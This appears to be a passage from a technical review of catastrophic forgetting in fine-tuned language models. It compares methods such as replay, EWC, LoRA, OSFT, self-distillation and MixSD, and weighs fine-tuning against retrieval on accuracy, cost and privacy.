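Catastrophic forgetting also affects skills such as writing code or following instructions. The simplest way to measure it is to test the model before and after training and subtract one score from the other. Joshi and colleagues calculate one difference for the new task and another for nine groups of earlier abilities, including mathematics, common sense and refusing harmful requests. They choose training settings based on the sum of the two differences.

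Choosing training settings by the new task alone can damage a model's other abilities. In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, the settings with the best combined score gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 elsewhere. The settings with the best chemistry score gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 elsewhere. Forgetting wasn't always avoidable, since a gain of 23.3 points on bar examination questions came with a drop of 9.9 elsewhere. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging runs from the safe ones, so a developer has to test the other abilities directly.

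Average scores can also hide forgetting. Suppose a model loses 12% of the answers on a test and gains a different 7%. The average falls by only five points, but a user who relied on the lost answers is no better off for the gains. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count each question that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. On multiple-choice tests, they subtract the number expected from lucky guesses:

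F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a is accuracy as a fraction and k is the number of options. If accuracy in the invented example fell from 80% to 75% with four options, chance would account for 1.7 of the 12 points, leaving 10.3.

With this measure, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in nearly 30 cases of real post-training. Forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics often improved, and larger models tended to forget less. Experiments that fine-tune on narrow data usually find much more damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities. Developers' datasets are larger and more varied, which probably explains much of the difference. Results also depend on the choice of tests, and *CapTrack* (2026) points out that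 most studies cover only a small part of what people use models for.

### Abilities that remain but don't appear

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) studied which abilities a model loses when it learns facts. They fine-tuned three assistants, each with three to four billion weights, on 9,600 questions and answers from either biomedical articles or technical documents. Recall of the new facts rose by 15 points on average. The table shows how other abilities changed.

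| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| Mathematics | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| Writing code | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | −0.4 | – | – |

In the last test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the printed options, so it didn't have to write anything. The other tests required written answers, and the model's had become short, like the training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." On the reasoning tasks, the share of replies in which the marking program couldn't find an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

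Much of the damage therefore seems to be a change in how the models answer. Joshi and colleagues saw the same split between tests that require writing and tests with fixed options. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that fitting a teacher's style alone can cause errors on tasks a model had mastered, even if the teacher is always correct. But a stable multiple-choice score doesn't prove the model kept all its knowledge, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. A change of style also can't explain the errors Kaplan and colleagues found. Their test questions had the same format as the training questions, and accuracy stayed high when the model trained on that format without new facts.

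A better way to tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge is to retrain the model on some of the old material and test it on the rest. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At various points in this training, they copied the model, retrained the copy on half of the original questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end scored 96%.

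The retraining questions contained no answers to the test questions, so the facts must have remained in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and argue that the first training steps on a new task undo the connection between stored knowledge and the way a task elicits it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that forgotten facts can return without retraining on old material. They first trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group's facts had a different set of possible answers, such as different cities. Then they trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined again.

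Their explanation splits an update into a shift common to all facts and smaller changes specific to each one. The common shift arises because all the new answers come from one set, so every training step pushes the model towards that set and moves the network's representations of old facts in the same direction. This favours the new answers over the old ones but leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact. The network also rescales its representations to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. The model eventually needs those details to tell the new facts apart, and further training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, the fact-specific changes build up and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the scores of old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

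A further experiment used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that had learned real facts in ordinary pretraining. Training on facts about invented people again made recall of the old facts collapse and then recover. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. The kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift probably stayed useful, which would explain why training didn't undo it. For both kinds of new fact, removing the largest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but the edited model still knew more old facts than the unedited model had when its recall of new facts was at the same level.

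Palit and colleagues therefore regard only the slow decline as real loss. It resembles the interference in Kaplan and colleagues' memory model, since each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts most similar to it. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some false answers in their own experiments may also be failures of recall. A user who asks where Milan is gets the same wrong answer whether the fact is hidden or lost, but a developer may be able to recover a hidden fact with a little more training.

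## Methods that limit forgetting

A little retraining can bring back hidden facts, but most developers would rather not lose them. Replay prevents forgetting by keeping old examples in the training data. Other methods restrict changes to the weights, and a newer group trains the model on text close to what it would have written anyway. This newer group looks the most promising for teaching new facts, but it depends on the model being able to use a fact when it reads one.

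### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. A developer teaching a model about Tarn Logistics might use batches of 20 examples, with 16 about Tarn and four old questions about other companies, mathematics or code. While the model still answers the old questions correctly, their gradients are small and hardly affect the weights. If the Tarn examples start to damage an old answer, the gradient for that question grows and moves the model back toward the correct answer.

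In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) compared replay with several methods that restrict changes to the weights. T5-Large, an older language model, learned a series of tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. The table shows its average accuracy on all the tasks after it learned the last one.

| Method | 5 tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
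| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Penalty on important weights (EWC) | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Adapters kept orthogonal to one another (O-LoRA) | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Orthogonal subspaces (OSFT) | 75.9 | 71.3 |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Replay reduced forgetting a lot, but it takes storage and training time, and it protects only what the old examples cover. The developer also needs the old data, which a firm that downloads an open-weight model often doesn't have.

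In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a way to limit forgetting that needs only general prompts. After SFT, the model writes replies to these prompts, and further training moves its token probabilities back towards the original model's. For a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, this raised the average on six older tests from 53.4% to 60.2%, compared with the original model's 65.5%. The chemistry score fell by only 0.2 points, but the method requires a second round of training.

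### Restricting changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, adds a penalty for moving the weights that matter most to old tasks:

L = L_new + (c/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new examples, θ_i* is the original value of weight i, and c sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient for that weight on old data. It is large when a small change to the weight strongly affects old predictions. A weight with an F of 100 that moves by 0.01 adds as much to the penalty as a weight with an F of 1 that moves by 0.1.

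*MIXSD* (2026), a study of fact learning, supports treating weights differently. It compared about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes. The distance the weights had moved barely predicted forgetting, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.34. A measure of how concentrated the movement was in weights with high Fisher information predicted it better, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.82. Even so, EWC did worse than replay in the table above. It also needs old data to calculate F and has to store two extra numbers for every weight.

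LoRA limits an update by training few numbers, while sparse memory fine-tuning limits which parts of the network the update can change. A memory layer contains a large table of slots, and the network reads only a few of them for each token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only the slots most specific to the new text, which it chooses with TF-IDF. This score from document search multiplies how often the new text uses a slot by the logarithm of how rare the slot is elsewhere. If the Tarn notice uses a slot 50 times and one in a hundred other batches uses it, the slot scores 50 × log 100, or about 230. If the notice uses a slot 200 times but every other batch also uses it, the slot scores zero and stays fixed.

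Most language models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) shows how to add them to an existing model. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) then compared the methods by training a Qwen model on medical exam questions. In the table, perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower number means better predictions. The original model's scores were calculated from the reported changes.

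| Method | Medical questions (% correct) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | General-knowledge questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | about 13.1 | about 25.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Sparse memory, added to the network | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |

LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less, but it still lost about six points of general knowledge. Sparse memory learned less but forgot almost nothing, and a variant that learned more (36.9%) lost about one point. LoRA can also stop limiting forgetting as training continues. In the comparison by Nayak and colleagues, a single adapter trained on 15 tasks in a row ended with 1.6% accuracy.

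Their own method, orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), trains the full weight matrices but restricts the direction of each change. It first splits every matrix into a sum:

W = Σ σ_j u_j v_jᵀ

Each term responds to one direction in the input, v_j, and writes to one direction in the output, u_j, with strength σ_j. OSFT assumes that the strongest terms hold the most important knowledge and protects them. It protects more terms in layers whose outputs resemble their inputs, because such layers mostly pass information along and are sensitive to changes. During training, it removes the protected part from each gradient G:

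G′ = G − UUᵀ G VVᵀ

U and V contain the protected output and input directions. Before the next task, the program splits the matrices again.

The protection is only partial. Suppose W is a two-by-two matrix with 5 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and OSFT protects the first direction. The formula then sets only one of the gradient's four entries to zero. Two of the remaining entries connect the first direction to the second, so training can still change how the matrix handles protected inputs.

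Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on eight tasks in sequence, including coding, arithmetic and questions in several languages. Average accuracy afterwards was 48.4% with OSFT, 41.3% with O-LoRA and 23.0% with standard fine-tuning. Training on all eight tasks at once gave 52.3%. Outside the eight tasks, a multilingual reading score rose from 23.5% to 35.8%, while the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 26.1% to 7.7%.

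The software company Red Hat, which employs several of the researchers, includes OSFT in a commercial product. Its article *OSFT explained* (2026) compares the method to writing in the blank space on a whiteboard and leaving everything else untouched, but the mathematics result doesn't fit that description. The article suggests opening 30% of the model to training as a starting point, but Nayak and colleagues report that performance drops sharply when OSFT protects the wrong number of directions. Splitting the matrices repeatedly also takes computing time, and a long series of tasks may use up the unprotected space.

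### Forgetting and the shift in outputs

Instead of restricting the weights, a developer can try to limit how much the model's answers change. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original model's probability for each possible answer y, and q is the trained model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Suppose "Yes" and "Correct" are equally good answers to a question, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or 0.09. If it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.36. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the second case gives 1.15.

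Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all say "Correct" could shift the model more than reinforcement learning would, even though the model's original answer was already right. Reinforcement learning that rewards "Correct" and the original answer equally would not push the model to change.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the shift in a model's outputs on the new task determines how much it forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. At similar scores on the new task, the RL models kept more of their older abilities. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and a developer can measure the divergence without any old data.

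A further experiment tested other explanations on a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. SFT on the correct labels calculated to cause the smallest shift caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that the choice of training targets matters more than the algorithm.

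RL keeps the shift small because it trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose a model gives one right answer a probability of 0.3, another right answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. If training keeps only the right answers it samples, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, still in a ratio of 3 to 1. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no other distribution that is always right is closer to the original. They measure closeness by KL divergence with the new distribution first in the formula, whereas the best predictor of forgetting has the original first. This difference may not matter much, since the version used in the proof explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small network.

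The study doesn't identify a mechanism by which a shift on new prompts damages other abilities, and it didn't test very large models. Learning new facts also requires some shift, whatever the method. A model that gives "Okoro" a probability of 0.02 can't learn to answer "Okoro" without a large change in its predictions at that word. A developer can only try to keep its predictions at the other words unchanged.

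### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the main method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, trains a model on its own outputs without needing a score for them. It works like the self-distillation in the section on weight updates. The student generates an answer, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given an example answer and, for new facts, the source article as well. After each step, the training program moves the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

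Suppose the student writes "The chief executive of Tarn Logistics is Marsh". With the notice in its context, the teacher would probably have begun the same way, so the opening words hardly affect the weights. After "is", the teacher gives "Okoro" a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.02, so most of the learning happens there. SFT on the example "Okoro took over in March" would also have changed the model's phrasing.

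To test how well the methods teach new facts, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about nine natural disasters of 2025, based on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for SFT and 91% for the untrained model with the right article in its context. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. Continued pretraining on the articles scored 9% on the test questions and 7% on the indirect ones, but it was done without the large-scale rewriting of the text that such training needs.

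They measured forgetting only in separate experiments on skills. The older-test columns show averages over six tests, on which the original model scored 65.5%.

| New skill | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After SDFT (%) | Older tests after SFT (%) | Older tests after SDFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
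| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

These are large differences, but the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new skill. Joshi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way can cause avoidable forgetting, so SFT with more carefully chosen settings might have forgotten less. The gains on the new skills may not be general either. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical comparison of self-distillation and SFT, finds little difference between them when a model learns a single task.

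SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the teacher uses the text it is given. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with seven billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. On the disaster questions, giving the teacher the article without the worked answer lowered the score from 89% to 75%.

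The student can also pick up the teacher's habits. Some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this. Another limitation is harder to fix: SDFT does not work well for changing a model's general way of answering, such as getting it to write out its reasoning when it doesn't already do so.

### Changing only the words that carry the fact

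*MIXSD* proposes mixed contextual self-distillation (MixSD), which prepares the training text in advance. The original model writes each answer one token at a time, and a random choice at each token determines whether the model is given the correct answer. A 70% chance of being given it worked well throughout the experiments. Tokens written with and without the correct answer form one continuous text, which the developer then uses for ordinary SFT.

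This removes most of the wording to which the model gives a low probability. Tokens with a probability below about one in 3,000 made up 27% to 42% of ordinary SFT answers about new facts, compared with 4% to 8% of the mixed ones.

It also puts some false answers into the training data. In the Tarn example, the model would write "Marsh" about 27% of the time, because the program hides the right answer for 30% of tokens and the model gives Marsh a probability of 0.90 without it. The model could still learn the fact, since Okoro would be the more common name. If the program hid the answer 70% of the time, Marsh would be more common. The invented facts in the experiments had no established alternative like Marsh, but recall still fell to between 71% and 85% at that setting.

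These facts described relationships among 50 made-up people, places and organizations. The table shows Qwen3 models' average scores on five general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. On-policy self-distillation here is similar to SDFT and uses eight student answers per question.

| Model size (weights) | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | On-policy self-distillation (%) | MixSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
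| 1.7 billion | 56.5 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 39.9 |
| 4 billion | 82.6 | 43.2 | 60.6 | 74.3 |
| 8 billion | 72.2 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 70.0 |

Every trained model recalled at least 94% of the new facts, but the test covered only the facts in the training examples, not whether the models could combine them or draw conclusions from them. On-policy self-distillation made the smallest model forget even more than SFT did, so training a model on its own outputs doesn't guarantee that it will forget less. This may be because small models are poor teachers.

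After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, half of the smallest model's errors on a general-knowledge test were names from the training data that had nothing to do with the question. MixSD nearly eliminated such errors. It also worked for replacing facts the models already knew, and the models with four and eight billion weights kept over 90% of their general performance. A method that directly edits selected weights also preserved general abilities, but it changed only 53% to 70% of the facts.

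MixSD requires one extra round of text generation, which takes less compute than generating new answers throughout training. The experiments only went up to models with eight billion parameters, so how well it works on much larger models is not yet known.

Methods that train on the student's answers have trouble with facts the student doesn't come close to mentioning. If the student answers a question about Tarn by describing the Rotterdam depot, there is no point in its answer where the chief executive's name should come next. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining a form of self-distillation with a small amount of SFT.

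In the first part, RoCo, the teacher scores each token of the student's answer with and without a reference answer in its context. The training weight for the token is

w = w₀ + β max(0, Δ − τ)

where Δ is the log-probability with the reference minus the log-probability without it. If the reference raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, Δ is log 8, or 2.08, and the token counts for more in training. Generic words get roughly the minimum, w₀. The constants β and τ control how strongly and how soon the extra weight applies.

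The second part, ACE, picks out names, dates, numbers and similar phrases in the reference and applies the ordinary SFT loss only to those tokens. It gives more weight to phrases missing from the student's answer. For the Tarn question, ACE would train the model to produce "Okoro" after the preceding words of the reference, but wouldn't train it to produce those preceding words.

Hong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on questions about recent news and entities shown in pictures. They measured the model's older abilities by its average score on six tests, including tests of image reasoning and safety.

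| Training | New facts (%) | Older abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 18.6 | 45.2 |
| SDFT with reference answers | 20.9 | 55.1 |
| RoCo | 23.7 | 56.6 |
| ACE | 25.1 | 53.6 |
| RoCo-ACE | 27.6 | 56.5 |

ACE alone provided much of the benefit. It is SFT with the loss computed only on the factual phrases, and it taught more facts than full SFT while doing far less damage. Training on the surrounding wording therefore seems to have been mostly harmful. Adding RoCo improved both scores, but it requires generating an answer and running the teacher over it twice.

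Even the best method answered just over a quarter of the questions correctly. It also needs a written reference from which a program can extract facts, and it would work less well when the answer is very short or the evidence is only in the image.

### Leaving part of the lesson in a prompt

Fast-Slow Training puts some of what a model needs to learn in its prompt, so the weights have less to learn. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, combined it with reinforcement learning, though the weight updates could also be supervised. Before each set of six training steps, a second model reads examples of failed answers and suggests edits to the prompt. The software keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. The model then writes answers using these prompts, and reinforcement learning trains its weights on the results.

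When trained to predict the output of computer programs, Qwen3-8B reached ordinary RL's best score in a third as many steps. Across several tasks, its KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower than with ordinary RL at the same score, partly because its weights had learned less. Without the special prompt, the trained model scored 25.1% on the program task, compared with 38.1% for a model trained with ordinary RL. With the prompt, it scored 43.1%.

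Tiwari and colleagues also trained one model on three tasks in a row: searching for evidence about factual claims, predicting program outputs, and answering physics questions. The model retained the first task about equally well under every method they compared, with final scores of 44% to 46%, but how well it learned the second task depended on the method.

| Method | Program outputs after all three tasks (%) |
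|---|---|
| RL | 20.4 |
| RL with 20% replay | 19.1 |
| RL with a penalty on KL divergence | 20.2 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

A model can keep its old abilities and still become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Replay and the KL penalty didn't help with it here.

Fast-Slow Training generated 18% to 48% more answers per step than RL, and its steps took up to twice as long, but it needed fewer answers overall to match RL's best score. None of the experiments taught new facts, and the method may be poorly suited to teaching them. If the prompt comes to include the fact that Okoro runs Tarn, the model will answer correctly by reading it there, and RL will do little to store the name in the weights.

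## Fine-tuning compared with giving the model text to read

Self-distillation and similar methods make fine-tuning less harmful, but a developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model the text it needs, such as a whole manual, pages found by a search, or notes from earlier work. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies that want answers about their own documents. Retrieval has usually outperformed fine-tuning in direct comparisons, although some of those comparisons used weak forms of fine-tuning.

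### Accuracy on new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues ran an early test on three small models in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about the articles. The researchers then either gave the models passages found by searching the articles or continued pretraining the models on the articles, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

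| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on paraphrases too | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

All three models did best with retrieval and no training, so training made them slightly worse at using the search results. But ten paraphrases are few by later standards. Tang and colleagues trained a model on thousands of tokens of rewritten text for every token of source text, and it almost matched an untrained model that had the right passage in its context.

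*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) seemed to reverse the result. The researchers tested three models with seven billion weights each on four-choice questions about events of 2024. Each question required the model to combine several facts.

| Method | Mistral (% correct) | Llama 2 (% correct) | Llama 2 Instruct (% correct) |
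|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| SFT | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

The design of this comparison favored SFT. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many test questions probably had a close match in the training data. The researchers also gave the SFT models a classifier that could only pick one of the options, and trained them for 20 passes over the training data. The models that used retrieval saw just three sample questions. On an older set of science questions, SFT raised accuracy by more than 40 points for every model and subject, while continued pretraining on a large collection of science facts barely helped. Much of SFT's advantage therefore probably came from practice with the type of question.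 Such practice is still useful to a firm whose customers keep asking similar questions, but the comparison doesn't show that SFT is better than retrieval at supplying new facts.

Retrieval can fail in its own way. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* points out that a model given the wrong passage will quote it accurately.

### What a model can infer

A model can often draw conclusions from a text in its context that it can't draw after training on the same text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, and asked it the same questions in both cases.

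The first test used the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' work on the reversal curse. The model either read statements that gave a name and then a description, or was fine-tuned on them. It then had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was almost always right when the statements were in context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, which is much worse than guessing. The wrong options were names that had followed descriptions elsewhere in the training data, and the fine-tuned model chose them regardless of what the description said.

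The researchers also built a larger set of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For example, it might learn that "gruds" are "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", and have to conclude that gruds are rony. Reading still beat fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversed statements, probably because other facts in the documents pointed to the same answers. Neither method did well on categories for which the documents gave only one fact.

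Fine-tuning improved when the researchers put the documents in the model's context, had it write rephrasings and conclusions, and added these to the training data. In many tests, the fine-tuned model then did better than the model that read the documents. This suggests that the weights can store the conclusions, but that training on the premises alone doesn't put them there. The experiments used only one model, which is now old, and the nonsense words may have made the documents harder to read than ordinary text. The model also handled very long contexts poorly, so for the largest datasets the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents to read.

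Fine-tuning is better at a different task, learning a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented simple languages with strict grammars, whose strings were made of symbols such as digits. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 correct strings, either as training data or in the context. A model passed the test if it gave new correct strings higher probabilities than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning generally did better when the test used the same language, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. The results of reading also depended much more on the choice of model and on which symbols the language used.

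Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons produced conflicting results because their conditions were unequal. Some researchers tested the two methods on different models or with different numbers of examples, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the training data.

### Cost per answer

Fine-tuning costs money before the first question, whereas reading costs money with every question. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared the two at the carmaker BMW, using questions about car manuals and reports of vehicle faults. They included the cost of wrong answers. The expected cost of getting a correct answer is

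C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of generating one answer, S is the share of answers that are correct, and V is the cost of having a person check an answer. R is the probability that the person tries again after a wrong answer, and H is the cost of finding the answer by hand. The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

Suppose retrieval costs $0.01 per answer and is right 90% of the time, while a fine-tuned model costs $0.002 and is right 50% of the time. If people retry after half of the wrong answers, a correct answer costs about $0.17 with retrieval and $0.47 with the fine-tuned model. Retrieval costs five times as much to run, but it saves far more than that difference in human work.

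The BMW results followed this pattern, with retrieval costing the most per request but the least overall. The fault reports were full of abbreviations and part numbers. On these, a model without retrieval cost $1.43 per correct answer, which was more than doing the work by hand, and fine-tuning hardly helped. The fine-tuned models had made only one or two passes through their training questions, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

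A fine-tuned model that is accurate enough can be cheaper than retrieval at high volume. GPT-4o's answers about the manuals averaged 166 tokens before fine-tuning and 26 afterwards, and the model no longer had to read ten retrieved passages. But hosting it cost $1.70 an hour regardless of use, so at the study's 2025 prices it would have become cheaper than retrieval at roughly 500 requests an hour.

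Putting a whole manual in the context is the most expensive choice. At the same prices, reading 100,000 tokens costs about $0.28 per request, compared with $0.003 for ten short passages, although providers often discount text they have recently processed.

### Correction, deletion and privacy

Suppose Okoro leaves Tarn Logistics. With retrieval, the firm replaces a page, and the next answer can use the new one. With fine-tuning, it has to prepare new training text, train the model and test it again. Sturm and colleagues assumed that training either of their Llama models would take at most an hour, but preparation and testing can take much longer. The retrained model may also still give the old name. Even after training with GRIN, Hou and colleagues' model gave its old answer at least once in five attempts for about a quarter of the questions.

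Deleting information is even harder, because a firm can delete a page from a collection but can't identify which weights hold the same information. It can remove a LoRA adapter, which also removes everything else the adapter learned, or return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without the page. Information in written notes is easier to delete than information in weights, but harder to delete than information in documents. The memory system in the study by Tablan and colleagues merges similar notes and writes new ones that generalize over several others, so information from a deleted note could survive in another note.

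Retrieval also lets a firm control who sees what, because the search can skip documents an employee isn't allowed to read. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for everybody, so training it on personnel files could expose them to anyone who asks the right question. The firm could train a separate adapter for each group of employees, but would then have to maintain them all. Retrieval poses a privacy risk too, since it sends confidential passages to whoever runs the model.

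### Agents that learn with fixed weights

Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment tested whether notes could replace some training. After each attempt at a task, agents wrote a note stating a rule. Every agent could already search about 700 policy documents, so any improvement had to come from the notes. Some agents were told only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

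| Model | Feedback used for notes | Success rate over four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No notes | 6.4 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 10.3 |
| Mistral Large | Correct actions after a failure | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No notes | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct actions after a failure | 39.7 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine of the 97 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth. It solved 22 tasks that it had never solved without notes. But after solving a task, it repeated that success on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With notes based only on success or failure, it did so 88% of the time, though it had solved fewer tasks to begin with.

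Mistral Large scored even higher, at 28.9%, when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5. A firm could therefore use a strong model to write notes for a cheaper one, or keep its notes when it changes models.

The notes seem to have helped only when an agent repeated a task. Each agent tried every task once before repeating any, so it already had dozens of notes when it first tried the later tasks. Yet first attempts went about as well as they did without notes. The researchers think this is because each task depended on its own rule. They didn't fine-tune either model on the same corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT would have done better.

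### Can a model learn a new field by reading?

Bank rules combine familiar ideas, such as accounts and fees. In a March 2026 LessWrong essay and the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes argued that a model with fixed weights couldn't master a truly new body of concepts by reading about it.

Byrnes imagines training a model on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model wouldn't be able to answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

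The reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A book explains eigenvectors in terms of matrix multiplication, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. The network has to work through these dependencies in a single forward pass to choose its next token, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. If the subject takes more consecutive steps to work through than the network has layers, one pass isn't enough.

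Byrnes doesn't think that taking notes would help, because the model's weights would be the same on the next pass and the notes would just be more text that it can't understand. By contrast, a student who spends weeks on the same books starts to understand sentences that were once meaningless, because the student's brain changes along the way.

One reader replied that written reasoning removes the limit on consecutive steps. Each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can take up to 100,000 steps in sequence. The model could also learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. However, a token carries very little information compared with the thousands of numbers inside the network.

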